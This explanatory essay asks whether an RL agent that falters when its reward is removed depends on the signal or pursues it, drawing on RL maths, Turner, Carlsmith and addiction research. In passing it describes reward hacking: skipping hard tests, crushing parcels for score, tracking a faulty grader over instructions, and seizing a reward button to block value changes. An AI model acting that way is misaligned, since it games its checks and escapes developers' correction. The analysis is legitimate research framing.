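# Dependence on a Reward Signal or Pursuit of It: How to Tell Them Apart

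## What is being asked, and four possible explanations

In reinforcement learning, a computer system learns by trial and error. It acts, some process scores the action, and a training program adjusts the system so that high-scoring actions become more likely. The score is called the *reward signal*. A system trained with this signal may perform worse when the signal is removed. It may have learned behaviour that relies on the signal, much as a driver who has always followed a satnav gets lost without it. Or it may pursue the signal and give up other aims to get it. Researchers working with animals and drug patients met this ambiguity long before anyone trained a language model.

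A system shows *behavioural dependence* on a reward signal if removing the signal changes its behaviour, for whatever reason. It shows *pursuit* if it chooses actions because it expects them to produce the signal.

Suppose a software agent in a warehouse sorts parcels into chutes. It reads each label through a camera and picks a chute, and a small display in the camera's view then shows a score of 1 for the right chute or 0 for a wrong one. When an engineer switches the display off, the agent's accuracy falls from 95% to 70%. The agent is behaviourally dependent on the display, but this result doesn't show whether it pursues the score.

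### What the engineer switched off

The score in a system like this exists in more places than the display. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023), a report on whether AI systems might fake good behaviour during training, breaks the reward process into stages. Sensors collect data on what the system did. A person, an automatic check, or a *reward model* (a second network that imitates human ratings) then turns the data into a number. A computer stores the number, and the training program uses it to change the system's *weights*, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network. The process that produces the score is the *grader*, which in the warehouse is a barcode reader at the foot of each chute.

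The weights hold a *policy*, a rule that turns inputs into actions. Behzadan, Yampolskiy and Munir (2018), in *Emergence of Addictive Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, give the standard mathematics. At time $t$ the agent is in a state $s_t$, takes an action $a_t$ and receives a reward. Training aims at the policy with the highest expected return, where the return is

$$R_t = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k r_{t+k}$$

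and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, discounts rewards that come later. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a point due ten parcels from now counts for about a third of a point today. One common method, Q-learning, keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the return from each action in each state, and corrects the estimate after every reward. Where one parcel has no bearing on the next, the correction is just

$$Q \leftarrow Q + \nu\,(r - Q)$$

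with $\nu$ as the learning rate. Suppose the estimate for "Leeds label, chute 4" is 0.80 and $\nu$ is 0.1. A score of 1 lifts the estimate to 0.82, and a score of 0 drops it to 0.72. The agent then mostly picks the chute with the highest estimate. In a neural network there is no table of estimates to edit, so the training program changes the weights instead, but the reward does the same job.

The training program needs the reward $r$ to compute the update, but the policy takes only a state and returns an action, so the agent does not need to receive the score. The warehouse agent sees its score only because somebody put a display in front of the camera. Language models usually have no such display. The grader marks an answer after the model has finished writing it and sends the mark to the training program.

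### Three things "removal" can mean

An engineer can stop the reward but leave learning on, so that the training program keeps updating with a reward of zero after every parcel. Under the rule above, the estimate for the right chute loses a tenth of its value with each parcel bearing the same label, falling from 0.95 to below 0.10 after 22 parcels. If the estimates for the wrong chutes were already 0.10, the agent now starts to try them. This decline is gradual, and it changes the policy itself (psychologists call the animal counterpart *extinction*).

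The engineer can instead leave the weights alone and remove the score from the inputs. This is what happened in the warehouse, provided nobody was training the agent at the time. The agent follows the same rule as before, but it now sees a dark panel where there used to be a digit. The effect can show up almost at once, and further sorting will not change the rule.

A fixed policy that never sees its reward cannot react to the reward's removal. The same weights and inputs give the same actions, or the same distribution of actions if the policy is partly random. If such a model gets worse after its developers turn the grader off, something else must have changed. Whether a policy is fixed needs checking, because, as Carlsmith points out, a developer may release a model to customers and still sample its conversations, score them and update the weights.

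The last kind of removal changes what the system believes. Suppose the display stays on and the weights stay fixed, but someone puts a notice in front of the camera saying that nobody is grading today. A simple sorter cannot read the notice and carries on, but a language model can read it and may change its behaviour if that behaviour depends on who it believes is grading. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a study from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research and the AI developer OpenAI, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) consider a model that acts on what it believes its grader rewards. With no grader present, the approval that guided the model is undefined, and its behaviour is no longer tied to what the developers intended. They add that such a model can be wrong about whether a grader is there. This kind of removal depends on the model's belief, so a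 grader may be running the whole time.

Switching off the display can do several of these things at once. It removes an input, and it gives an agent that can draw the inference evidence that nobody is grading. If the display shares a cable with the training program, the agent's weights also start to drift. An experimenter who reports only that she "removed the reward" hasn't told readers which of these changes occurred.

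### Four explanations for the drop

If the weights are fixed and the display is dark, there are at least four possible explanations for the missing 25 percentage points.

The agent may sort by *habit*. A habit is a response that a situation triggers and that past reward has strengthened, and the agent performs it without checking what it brings now. The display was lit all through training, so a lit panel was part of every situation in which the agent learned to sort. Without the lit panel, the agent faces a situation it has never encountered, and some of its responses go wrong. The meaning of the digits is irrelevant here, and a plain lamp in the same spot might have had the same effect. Models can learn quite elaborate responses in this way. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), the blog post that accompanied their study,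 gives the example of a programming model that always marks difficult software tests as "skip". This earns reward, and the model can have learned to do it without any reasoning about the reward process.

Or the agent may *use the score as information*. Suppose 70% of parcels go to addresses with a permanent chute, and the warehouse reassigns the chutes for the other 30% at the start of each shift. An agent that can see its scores finds the new chutes after a few misses. An agent that can't see them keeps using yesterday's chutes, gets nearly all of those parcels wrong, and ends up at about 70%. That would explain the entire drop, even though the agent cares about the score only as a way to find the right chutes and would have no use for a display stuck at 1.

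de Font Reaulx makes a related proposal about minds in general in a set of 2026 slides. On this view a reward signal is to value what the image on the retina is to distance: evidence that updates an estimate, while the estimate is about something else. A manufactured reward is then like an optical illusion. The proposal concerns how a mind learns what is worth having, which is a bigger matter than which chute is open today, but the logic carries over. To rely on a gauge is not yet to want the needle in a particular place.

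The third possibility is *instrumental pursuit*, in which the agent seeks the score because it serves some other end. Carlsmith compares this to an employee who wants good performance reviews in order to get a raise and eventually a nicer house. The warehouse might withdraw low-scoring agents for retraining, and an agent with some aim of its own might seek high scores to avoid that. Carlsmith also describes a more benign version, in which the AI wants its designers to get raises and knows that its own high scores will help them. The fourth possibility is *terminal pursuit*, in which the agent seeks the score for its own sake, like an employee who simply values good reviews.

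Either form of pursuit explains the result only if the agent takes a dark display to mean no score. If the agent cares about the logged marks and expects the barcode reader to keep logging them out of sight, it has every reason to sort as well as before. Carlsmith allows for such differences, since a system might aim at any component of the reward process: the sensor data, the rating, or the weight update that follows. The 70% figure is also awkward for pursuit, because an agent that had stopped trying and chose at random among ten equally busy chutes would get only about one parcel in ten right. Anyone who favours pursuit has to explain why most of the skill remained. Perhaps habit accounts for the remaining skill, since more than one of these explanations can be true of the same system.

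The mixture can also change from one setting to the next. Højmark and colleagues suggest that a model might follow rough rules about what pleases users in ordinary chat, yet reason explicitly about graders on tasks that resemble its training. They therefore treat the tendency as a property of a model on a given range of inputs. They also don't separate instrumental from terminal pursuit, because the two look alike while a grader is watching. The two can differ once graders no longer control anything else the model cares about, because only a terminal seeker still has a reason to please them.

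### Whether the signal wins

Pursuit can be strong or weak. An employee may enjoy good reviews and still refuse to falsify one. *Override* is pursuit that wins when it conflicts with the system's other aims. Whether it occurs is a separate question from which of the four explanations is correct, and the question arises only for instrumental and terminal pursuit, because in the other two the system doesn't want the score. Suppose the barcode reader gives full marks for parcels that the agent has crushed, and crushing them is quicker. An agent that values both the score and intact parcels has to choose between them, and we can't predict its choice from the 25-point drop.

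(A habit can do the same damage, of course. An agent that learned to press hard on every parcel will crush the fragile ones, without having weighed anything against anything.)

Behzadan and colleagues define machine addiction by a conflict of this general kind. They count behaviour as addictive if the agent compulsively pursues short-term reward at the expense of its long-term total. Their definition does not involve removal. They altered the computer game Snake, in which a snake eats seeds, grows longer, and dies if it runs into a wall or itself. Their version adds a "drug" fruit that gives $k$ times as much reward as a seed and lengthens the snake by $u$ cells, which makes the rest of the game harder. On an 8-by-8 grid, agents with a rewarding drug scored lower than agents for which the fruit gave no reward and added no length. The agents with the rewarding drug also ate slightly more drug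 than seed, but the difference was not significant.

The experiment supports less than the word "addictive" suggests. The formal test is met when eating the drug leaves the snake in a worse position but still has the higher estimated value. An agent that correctly accepts a smaller loss later for a large prize now would meet this test without being compulsive. The paper also derives a sufficient condition for addiction, $(k-1)/\gamma > n^2 - L_0$, where $n$ is the side of the grid and $L_0$ the snake's starting length. It reports that the third experiment meets this condition, but with $k = 6$, $\gamma = 0.9$, $n = 8$ and $L_0 = 4$, the left side is about 5.6 and the right side is 60. Missing a sufficient condition does not rule the behaviour out, but the theory no longer predicts it. The snake also has no aim apart from reward, so the experiment sets reward now against reward later and cannot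 show reward overriding another aim. The useful part of the paper is its approach of looking at what an agent gives up.

### How medicine separated dependence from addiction

Doctors have had to make the same distinction. From 1987 to 2013, their main diagnostic handbook, the American Psychiatric Association's *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* (DSM), obscured it by using "dependence" to mean compulsive drug-seeking. In *What's in a Word?*, O'Brien, Volkow and Li (2006) explain how this happened. O'Brien sat on the committee that revised the DSM's third edition in the 1980s. Its members agreed that they were defining compulsive drug-seeking but disagreed on what to call it. Some wanted "addiction". Others thought that word pejorative and preferred "dependence", which won by a single vote and went into the 1987 revision.

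O'Brien and his co-authors call that decision "a serious mistake", because "dependence" already had a medical meaning. *Physical dependence* is the body's adaptation to repeated doses. An animal given an opiate for the first time begins to adapt after that dose, so the second has a noticeably weaker effect, which is called *tolerance*. Stopping suddenly after several days of doses brings on withdrawal. Antidepressants and beta-blockers can also produce physical dependence. *Addiction* is a loss of control over intense urges to take a drug, even when doing so has bad consequences. Because the same word was used for both, clinicians who saw tolerance and withdrawal in patients on prescribed opioids concluded that the patients were addicts and held back pain relief. Some patients refused treatment because they also feared addiction.

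Dependence and addiction can each occur without the other. Szalavitz, Rigg and Wakeman (2021), in *Drug dependence is not addiction*, cite the antidepressant paroxetine and the blood-pressure drug clonidine, which cause dependence but not addiction. People who come off them do not crave them. Quitting cocaine doesn't cause the vomiting or sweating that quitting heroin does, but the cravings are typically severe and people may well go back to it.

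Nearly all pain patients who take opioids for months become physically dependent, but Szalavitz and colleagues put the share who become addicted at around 8% or lower. The estimate depends on the definition used. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's prescribing guideline (CDC, 2022) cites recent estimates for adults on long-term opioid therapy of 5.2% to 9.0% for moderate to severe opioid use disorder, and 23.9% to 26.5% if mild cases are included. Even at the highest estimate, about three in four patients do not have the disorder.

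DSM-5, the 2013 edition, dropped "dependence" as the name of the diagnosis. Clinicians now diagnose opioid use disorder when a patient meets at least two of eleven criteria within a year. Two of the criteria are tolerance and withdrawal, so a pain patient who developed both while taking opioids as prescribed would qualify under that rule alone. The checklist in CDC's *Opioid Use Disorder* includes the manual's exception that neither criterion counts for people who take opioids solely under appropriate medical supervision. The other nine include craving, failed attempts to cut down, use in dangerous situations, and neglect of work and family. Several of them describe override in humans, where a person takes the drug at the expense of other things they care about.

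A patient can meet the withdrawal criterion either by showing the symptoms or by taking opioids to relieve or avoid them. In the parcel sorter's terms, the symptoms are a disruption after removal and taking a pill to prevent them is instrumental pursuit, so a single diagnostic criterion can cover both.

The comparison with AI fails because a model has no body that must return to equilibrium. A patient goes through withdrawal because tissue has adjusted to a drug and is out of balance until it adjusts back. The severity varies with the dose and the length of treatment, and the acute symptoms pass. If the sorter's weights are fixed and its work stays the same, it will be about as accurate on the hundredth day without the display as on the first. If the engineers turn learning back on, any change that follows is new learning rather than recovery. The sorter's drop in accuracy is not a sign of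 discomfort either. An opioid also acts on the patient's own nervous system with every dose, whereas a training reward goes to the training program, so a policy that never received the reward as an input has nothing to withdraw from.

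## How reward shapes behaviour, and when it could become a goal

If a policy never receives its reward, the reward has to affect behaviour by some other route. That route is the update to the weights. The smallest example is a policy with two actions, A and B, and one adjustable number for each, called a *logit*. The policy turns the logits into probabilities:

$$\pi(A) = \frac{e^{z_A}}{e^{z_A} + e^{z_B}}$$

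Both logits start at 0, so each action has a probability of 0.50. Suppose the policy happens to pick A, and the grader gives it a reward of 1. The training program uses a *policy-gradient* method, one of a family of algorithms that includes REINFORCE and PPO (proximal policy optimization). It shifts each logit in whichever direction makes the chosen action more likely, in proportion to the reward:

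$$z_i \leftarrow z_i + \alpha\, r\, \frac{\partial \log \pi(A)}{\partial z_i}$$

The learning rate $\alpha$ is 0.5. The derivative is $1-\pi(A) = 0.5$ for A's logit and $-\pi(B) = -0.5$ for B's. The logits therefore become 0.25 and -0.25, and the probability of A rises from 0.50 to 0.62. A second rewarded choice of A would take it to 0.71. With a reward of 0, neither logit would have moved. (PPO replaces $r$ with a measure of how far the result beat expectations, so a disappointing result makes the action less likely.)

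After the update, the policy consists of the numbers 0.25 and -0.25, and neither represents reward. The training program used the reward only as a multiplier, and the policy did not have to predict it.

A neural network computes its logits from many weights, so the update can change it in more ways. Roughly, the update strengthens whatever internal computation favoured A. If the parcel sorter picked chute 4 because the label read "Leeds", the link from "Leeds" to chute 4 gets stronger. If it picked chute 4 because it predicted that chute 4 would score well, the same reward of 1 instead strengthens the link from predicted score to choice. Which kind of computation dominates depends on what the network already contains and how often each kind leads to a rewarded action. Most of the disagreement about reward as a goal is about those two factors.

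### Turner's argument

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) objects to a common expectation that very capable agents trained on reward would try to maximise it. He thinks much of this expectation's appeal comes from the word "reward", and proposes "cognition-updater" as a replacement. In his example, a person trains an AI to put trash in a can by pressing a button whenever it succeeds. While the AI is putting trash away, its network is mostly processing information about trash, so each press strengthens rules such as "if there is trash in the centre of view, grab it". Later the AI correctly works out that the button triggers these updates. Turner asks why it would then press the button, since no past update has strengthened a decision made for the sake of the button, and pressing it would only make the AI press it more.

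Perhaps an early agent happens to compute "this will bring reward", and the reward then strengthens that computation. Turner replies that if the room is blue, the agent might just as well compute "this will make the wall blue", and nobody worries about agents that pursue blue walls. I find this the weakest step, because actions cause rewards, and the agent gets rewards in different rooms whether or not the walls are blue. The reply does show that a reward-related computation has to be present before training can strengthen it.

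Turner argues that selecting for high reward need not produce agents that aim at reward, since evolution selected for reproductive fitness without producing animals that aim at fitness. Selection for reward also selects, just as strongly, for anything that always accompanies reward. For example, if an agent earns reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, then training selects equally for reaching goals and for reaching red things.

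Some learning methods are mathematically guaranteed to reach the reward-maximising policy. Value iteration, for example, keeps a table of how good each state is and repeatedly passes value back from each state to the states that lead to it. If a drug on the other side of the world gave enough reward, its value would eventually reach the learner's current location, and the learner would set off to get it. Turner responds that these guarantees assume far more exploration than any real agent can do, since an agent that tried every action at least once would soon destroy itself.

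Turner adds that an agent that already cares about clearing trash and understands its own training has a reason not to press the button. Pressing it would make the agent care about the button, and less trash would get cleared. He credits Quintin Pope with the qualification that the agent might still want control of the button, to stop anyone from changing its values. An observer who saw an AI seize its reward button for this reason could easily think it was pursuing reward.

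The essay's conclusion is narrower than its title. Turner calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it reliably chooses getting reward without finishing the task over finishing the task without getting reward, which is close to override. He expects generally intelligent agents to have some weaker, secondary values about reward, and he doesn't rule out stronger ones. In 2023 he added a note that the essay addresses model-free policy-gradient methods. He also wrote that he had not yet analysed what changes when developers begin with a pretrained language model. Critics have focused on both limits.

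### Planners and language models

A *model-free* learner stores what to do in each situation, or how well each action has tended to turn out. A *model-based* learner predicts what its actions will lead to and picks the one with the best predicted outcome. If it makes that choice by adding up predicted reward, it is built to pursue reward.

Suppose the warehouse replaces its sorter with a planner of this kind. The planner might predict that the barcode reader will give full marks for a crushed parcel, and start crushing parcels without ever having earned a point that way. A model-free sorter would have to crush a parcel by accident before it could learn to do so. Turner's remark about exploration is therefore less reassuring about planners, which can find loopholes by prediction.

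Whether a system is model-based doesn't determine whether it pursues reward. A planner uses its own estimate of reward, which it may have learned only from parcels and chutes. That estimate might assign no reward to tampering with the score log, even if tampering would produce a high score. A model-free learner can also learn a policy that generalises so well that it seeks reward in new situations.

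In the online discussion of the essay, one reader sketched an experiment that would separate these cases. An agent does a simple task near its starting point on a grid. Far away, an automatic system sets a pattern of buttons, and the pattern at the end of the episode determines the reward. In 99% of episodes the pattern matches the agent's success at the task, and in the other 1% it is random. An agent that wants as much reward as possible should learn to go and set the buttons itself. The reader expected an ordinary policy-gradient agent almost never to do so if wrong settings carried heavy penalties. He expected a sizeable fraction of model-based agents to learn it even then, and agents designed for thorough exploration to do better still. Turner said his predictions would be roughly similar. These are forecasts rather than results, but they show that the two sides disagree less about mechanism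 than the essay's title suggests, and more about which kind of agent developers will build.

The reply about language models uses Turner's own account of how reward could become a goal. In his example, a person eats pizza, and the reward strengthens the thoughts she was having, perhaps about her friends and the nearby shop. If she was thinking "this pizza is going to be so rewarding", the reward strengthens that thought, and she becomes a little more like someone who cares about reward itself. Turner thinks the most direct path to reward optimisation starts with an agent that already makes some decisions for the sake of reward.

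The trash-collecting AI had no such thoughts at first, but a pretrained language model plausibly does. Its training text includes exams, marking schemes, software tests and descriptions of reinforcement learning, so it can represent what a checker would accept before it receives any reward. Turner also suggests that training more easily builds on concepts a network already has. For example, an agent that runs from wolves can quickly learn to run from bears. Similarly, a model that can already predict what a teacher will mark as correct should need little training to do the same for its own grader.

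This makes the path possible but does not show that training follows it. A pretrained model also has concepts of honest work, helpfulness and many unrelated things, and training can use any of them.

### Why tracking the grader might pay everywhere

Modern language models train on many kinds of task, and Turner acknowledges that this may favour a computation that helps with all of them. If an agent trains on both solving mazes and writing sonnets, its maze skills will be of little use for the sonnets, but thoughts about reward could be reinforced on both tasks.

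A toy policy with ten tasks, each with a right and a wrong answer, shows how large the effect can be. On each task, the logit for the right answer is the sum of two weights, one used only on that task and one shared across all ten. The shared weight belongs to the computation "give the answer the grader will accept". All weights start at 0, the logit for the wrong answer stays at 0, and the learning rate is 0.5 as before. The policy gives the right answer once on each task and earns a reward of 1 each time.

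Training on the first task raises its own weight and the shared weight by 0.25 each. Each later task raises the shared weight by less than the one before, because the right answer is already more likely. After ten tasks, the shared weight is 1.55, while no task-specific weight is above 0.25. If the same computation can identify the answer the grader rewards on an eleventh task, the policy gives that answer with a probability of 0.83, without any training on that task.

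Turner counters that training selects just as strongly for agents that simply do the rewarded activities. In the toy policy, a shared weight for "do what the instructions ask" would grow exactly as fast, as long as the instructions and the grader agree. They disagree when the grader is wrong. If a faulty software test rejects correct programs and accepts one written to fool it, a policy that follows the instructions earns nothing on that task, while a policy that tracks the grader still earns the point.

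The strongest form of the argument is that an agent able to predict its grader accurately loses no reward by acting on those predictions, and gains reward wherever the grader and the instructions disagree. How much pressure this creates depends on how often they disagree in training and how hard the grader is to predict. If graders are hard to predict and nearly always right, following the instructions is simpler and earns about the same reward.

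### A prediction error that learning cannot cancel

Addiction researchers have their own account of how a reward signal can capture behaviour, and it works through the learning rule itself. In *temporal-difference learning*, the family of methods that includes Q-learning, an agent can keep one estimate $V(s)$ for each state $s$ and compare it with what the next state brings:

$$\delta = \gamma\,[r_{t+1} + V(s_{t+1})] - V(s_t), \qquad V(s_t) \leftarrow V(s_t) + \nu\,\delta$$

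The difference $\delta$ is the *prediction error*. When the outcome is better than predicted, the error is positive and the estimate goes up. Once the agent predicts its rewards correctly, the error is zero and the estimate stops changing.

Redish (2004), in *Addiction as a Computational Process Gone Awry*, started from the hypothesis that the brain carries this error in the chemical dopamine. Cocaine raises dopamine directly. If dopamine is the error signal, the drug produces a positive error however well the animal predicted the dose. Dezfouli and colleagues (2009) write out the modified formula, which in slightly simplified notation is

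$$\delta^{c} = \max\big(\gamma\,[r_{t+1} + V(s_{t+1})] - V(s_t) + D,\; D\big)$$

where $D$ is the size of the drug's effect.

The "max" prevents the error from ever falling below $D$, so the estimate keeps growing. If the drug merely added $D$ to the error, the estimate would climb until it cancelled the extra amount, and learning would stop as usual. Suppose a drug has an ordinary reward of 1 and $D = 0.5$, and is followed by nothing else of value, with $\gamma = 1$ and $\nu = 0.1$. Without the drug effect, the estimate would settle at 1. With it, once the estimate passes 1, each dose adds another 0.05, so every hundred doses add 5. An agent that chooses by these estimates will eventually prefer the drug to any fixed alternative, even though the drug's ordinary reward is still 1.

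An effect called *blocking* offers a test of the model. If a rat has learned that a tone predicts food, and an experimenter then adds a light to the tone and keeps delivering the food, the rat learns little about the light. The tone already predicts the food, which leaves no error to learn from. A drug that always produces an error should make the rat learn about the light anyway, so blocking should fail.

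In the first test, Panlilio and colleagues found in 2007 that blocking did occur with cocaine in rodents, contrary to Redish's prediction (recounted in Jaffe, Pham and colleagues, 2014, *The Absence of Blocking in Nicotine High-Responders as a Possible Factor*). Jaffe and colleagues think cocaine may have been a poor test. It slows the removal of dopamine but tends to inhibit the firing of dopamine neurons, whereas nicotine increases the brief bursts of dopamine activity that seem to carry the error. The pharmacological point is reasonable, but Redish introduced the extra term for cocaine, so defending the model this way means giving up its original case.

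The experimenters ran their own test on 134 male rats, using either food or nicotine infusions as the reward. For ten days, one cue came either with the reward or separately from it. For four more days, all the rats received the reward together with a second cue. The rats could then press a lever that turned on the second cue, and the experimenters measured that lever's share of all lever presses, where 0.50 means no preference.

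| Reward | First cue had not predicted it | First cue had predicted it |
|---|---|---|
| Food | 0.69 | 0.59 |
| Nicotine | 0.55 | 0.57 |

Rats trained with food showed the expected blocking, in that they cared less about the second cue if the first had already predicted the food. Rats trained with nicotine showed no such difference. But neither nicotine group pressed for the second cue significantly more than chance, so the rats may have learned too little about it for blocking to be detectable. The direct test of whether the pattern differed between food and nicotine was also not significant ($p = 0.08$).

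Jaffe and colleagues base most of their case on the seven rats that had responded most strongly to the first nicotine cue. These rats' rate of pressing fell from 0.91 for the first cue to 0.74 for the second, which was not a significant drop. In the eight comparable food rats, the rate fell significantly, from 0.92 to 0.66. With only seven nicotine rats, the test could have missed a real drop. The experimenters also chose these rats for their high scores on the first cue, which makes a lower second score likely anyway. The result justifies repeating the experiment with more nicotine-responsive rats, but it doesn't offset the cocaine finding.

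Even a version of the model that passed these tests would cover only part of addiction. The review *Rethinking computational models of addiction* calls for models that take more account of context and psychology.

### Artificial agents with a "drug"

Behzadan and colleagues presented their Snake agents as an extension of Redish's model, but their drug works differently. A seed was worth 20 points and the drug fruit 30 or 120, depending on the experiment. These are ordinary rewards, so the agent's estimate can rise to match them, and the error then disappears. The experiments therefore lacked the persistent error that made Redish's agent keep raising its estimate.

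The training curves suggest that the agents with a rewarding drug may have scored low because they had not yet found a better way to play, rather than because they could not resist the drug. Behzadan and colleagues trained each version 20 times, for up to 22,000 iterations. The agents with a rewarding drug levelled off early, while the agents without one kept improving. The researchers suggest that the drug agents had got stuck in a mediocre strategy and that more random exploration might free them.

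Prasad (2026) found a much stronger effect in *A Transdiagnostic Space of Disorder-Like Phenotypes in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, which modelled seven psychological disorders by changing one training setting for each. For addiction, he put a goal in one corner of a grid and a "drug" tile in the opposite corner. The goal gave its reward only once, but the agent could collect the tile's bonus repeatedly. With bonuses of 0.01 and 0.02, agents spent almost no time on the tile. At 0.05 they spent half their time there, and at 0.1 about three-quarters.

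Prasad then moved the test to a three-dimensional environment in which agents saw only raw pixels. He trained five agents at each dose, for three million steps each:

| Drug bonus | Share of time at the drug | Share of actions that were forward moves |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00 | 0.73 |
| 0.1 | 0.63 | about the same |
| 0.3 | 0.78 | about the same |
| 0.6 | 0.74 | 0.76 |

The movement figures matter because an agent could also fail to reach its goal by no longer moving. Prasad's "depressed" agents, which were penalised for moving, went from 0.73 forward moves to 0.00 as a share of their actions, and they never visited the drug. The addiction setting changed where agents went but barely changed how much they moved, with the share dipping from 0.78 to 0.74. Prasad attributes this dip to a drug signal so dominant that seeking became less efficient, but with five agents per dose, chance is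 a simpler explanation.

The agents did what their training rewarded. Prasad used a discount factor of 0.99, so a bonus of 0.05 collected on every step has a discounted value of up to $0.05/(1-0.99) = 5$, and a goal rewarded only once has to be worth more than that for the agent to prefer it. The reward the agent trained on included this bonus, although from the designer's point of view the agent abandons its task. Like the snake's fruit, this drug produces an error that learning can cancel.

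Prasad next continued training the most severely affected grid agents. Time at the drug fell to 0.00 when he removed the bonus and was 0.68 when he kept it. Agents that had learned to avoid a threat recovered much less readily. After he removed the penalty, they took the avoided route in only 20% of their choices, because an agent that stays away never learns that the route is now safe. The drug agents kept visiting their tile, so they soon learned that it no longer gave the bonus. These results suggest that a behaviour's persistence may depend on what the agent observes and need not reflect how strongly the agent wants something.

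### Whether compulsion needs a represented goal

A simple rule could produce the behaviour in Prasad's experiment: head for the drug tile when it is in view, then stay close to it. A policy can store this rule in its weights, just as the two-action policy stored its preference for A. The rule includes no reference to reward or prediction of it, and it would count as a habit in the sense used for animals.

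In Prasad's grid version, the policy, which is the part of the network that chooses actions, shares its early layers with a part that estimates future reward. The policy may well have access to information about expected future reward, but we can't tell whether it uses that information from the time an agent spends at the tile.

Redish's agent consults an estimate that training derived from reward. A high estimate for a place reflects how well past visits went, including the drug's distortion, but it doesn't describe reward in a way the agent could apply to a new place. Turner's definition allows an agent to be a reward optimizer without explicitly representing reward. His definition concerns what the agent reliably chooses, whereas pursuit is a claim about why the agent chooses it.

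The essay *Two Notions of a Goal* distinguishes target states, which an agent's actions aim at, from the success metrics used in learning. A person who is learning also chooses actions at the same time, while an agent whose training has ended only chooses actions. Reward can therefore be the success metric throughout training even if the agent aims for a tile in the corner, or has no target and just follows a rule.

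The difference becomes visible when the reward changes. Suppose Prasad had frozen the weights of a drug-seeking agent and then switched off the bonus without changing how the tile looked. The agent would keep visiting the tile, as would any fixed policy that never observes its reward. This would look even more compulsive than the original behaviour. An agent that represented reward, and had some way to learn that the tile no longer gave any, could stop visiting it.

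## Taking the signal away

The most direct way to find out how much a system relies on a reward signal is to remove the signal. The experimenter can then measure how far and how quickly performance falls, whether it recovers when the signal returns, and whether the system searches for the signal in the meantime.

In the warehouse, accuracy fell by 25 percentage points, but the timing of the fall would be more informative. Suppose the display goes dark halfway through a shift. If the agent's habits depended on a lit panel, its accuracy should drop with the next parcel. If it used the scores to learn which chutes had moved, and can remember them, it should keep sorting at 95% until the chutes change again at the start of the next shift. An engineer who records only daily averages would miss this difference in timing.

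With fixed weights, the habitual sorter recovers to 95% as soon as the panel lights up again, while the one that uses the scores as information needs a few misses first. If the training program kept running while the panel was dark, the agent may have to relearn its old behaviour, which takes longer.

Search is the only one of the four measurements that bears directly on pursuit. The agent might swing its camera towards the panel or request the log file. A lack of searching isn't evidence if the agent has no means to search, as when its camera is bolted in place. An agent may also look for the scores without valuing them in themselves, because it needs them to find the right chutes.

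### What the learning rule does with a zero

If learning stays on, how much the lost signal disrupts behavior depends heavily on the training method. After one rewarded choice, the two-action policy had logits of 0.25 and -0.25 and picked A with a probability of 0.62. A reward of 0 changes neither logit, so if the grader breaks and returns 0 every time, the policy will still pick A with that probability after a million choices.

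Most training programs don't use the raw reward. They subtract a *baseline* $b$, an estimate of the reward to expect:

$$z_i \leftarrow z_i + \alpha\,(r - b)\,\frac{\partial \log \pi(A)}{\partial z_i}$$

With a baseline of 0.8, a reward of 0 counts as -0.8. The derivatives are now about 0.38 for A's logit and -0.38 for B's, so if the policy picks A, the logits move to 0.10 and -0.10. The probability of A falls from 0.62 to 0.55, so one missing reward reverses more than half of the increase from the earlier reward.

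If the policy had picked B instead, the same rule would have lowered the probability of B and raised that of A to 0.73. A's logit loses 0.15 in 62% of cases and gains 0.25 in the other 38%, so the changes cancel out on average. While both actions earn 0 and the baseline stays at 0.8, the preference for A moves up and down at random rather than falling steadily.

Developers of language models often have the model write several answers to the same prompt and use the group's mean reward as the baseline. Answer $i$ out of $G$ then counts as

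$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} r_j$$

(*Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) uses the same subtraction to check predicted rewards against real ones.) If the broken grader gives every answer 0, the mean and every difference are also 0, so the behaviour persists again. But under the Q-learning rule, the sorter's estimate for the right chute shrank with every unrewarded parcel. The same broken grader can therefore produce perfect persistence, random wandering or steady decline, depending on the learning algorithm, and none of these outcomes is evidence of desire.

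### Extinction in animals

Animals can notice that a reward has stopped, and they usually give up gradually. In *Dopamine and Calcium Dynamics in the Nucleus Accumbens Core during Food Seeking*, researchers trained rats to press a lever for two food pellets, which arrived with a four-second light. After four days, most of the rats were completing all 75 trials in a session. The researchers then withheld both the pellets and the light. After six sessions, the rats were pressing far less than before ($t(59) = 14.77$, $p < 0.0001$). They also pressed less on a second lever that had never had any effect, so part of the decline was not specific to the lever that had delivered food.

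The researchers next switched the light on once and let each press turn it on again, still without food. Pressing on the first lever rose compared with the last extinction session ($p = 0.0125$). The six sessions had not erased what the rats had learned, since the light brought back some of the pressing. Because the light had disappeared along with the food, the missing food may not have been the only cause of the earlier decline.

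Extinction is hard to explain with a simple update rule. Gallistel (2025) objects in *Reconceptualized Associative Learning* that such rules treat a missing reward as an event, although it has no physical properties and no sensor can register it. If rewards arrive at random times, there is no particular moment when one fails to arrive. Gallistel proposes instead that animals track how often rewards arrive. In one set of experiments, animals checked a food hopper about 18 times as often as they could expect food, across a very wide range of rates. An animal that tracks the rate of reward would stop searching once it detected that the rate had changed.

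When the reward stops, pressing sometimes rises before it falls. This *extinction burst* looks like a search for the missing reward. The mice in *Intravenous fentanyl self-administration in male and female C57BL/6J and DBA/2J mice* had learned to press a lever for infusions of an opioid. When the lever stopped delivering the drug, they pressed it significantly more in the first session than they had before ($p < 0.001$), but by the seventh session they pressed it significantly less than in the first ($p < 0.001$). Opioid withdrawal might also contribute to such a burst.

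Bursts are less common than their reputation suggests. *Prevalence of the extinction burst and its attenuation during treatment* (1995) surveyed applied research and found them in only 24% of 113 sets of data. *Early extinction effects following intermittent reinforcement* (Lattal, Kuroda and Cook, 2020) found little evidence of them after intermittent reward. Definitions account for some of the disagreement, since a rise in the first minute can disappear in an average over the whole session. *An experimental analysis of the extinction‐induced response burst* (Katz and Lattal, 2020) put nine pigeons through at least five cycles to see when bursts occur and whether they repeat. *The extinction burst* (Nist and Shahan, 2021) notes that few experiments have studied the burst directly, even though belief in it is widespread.

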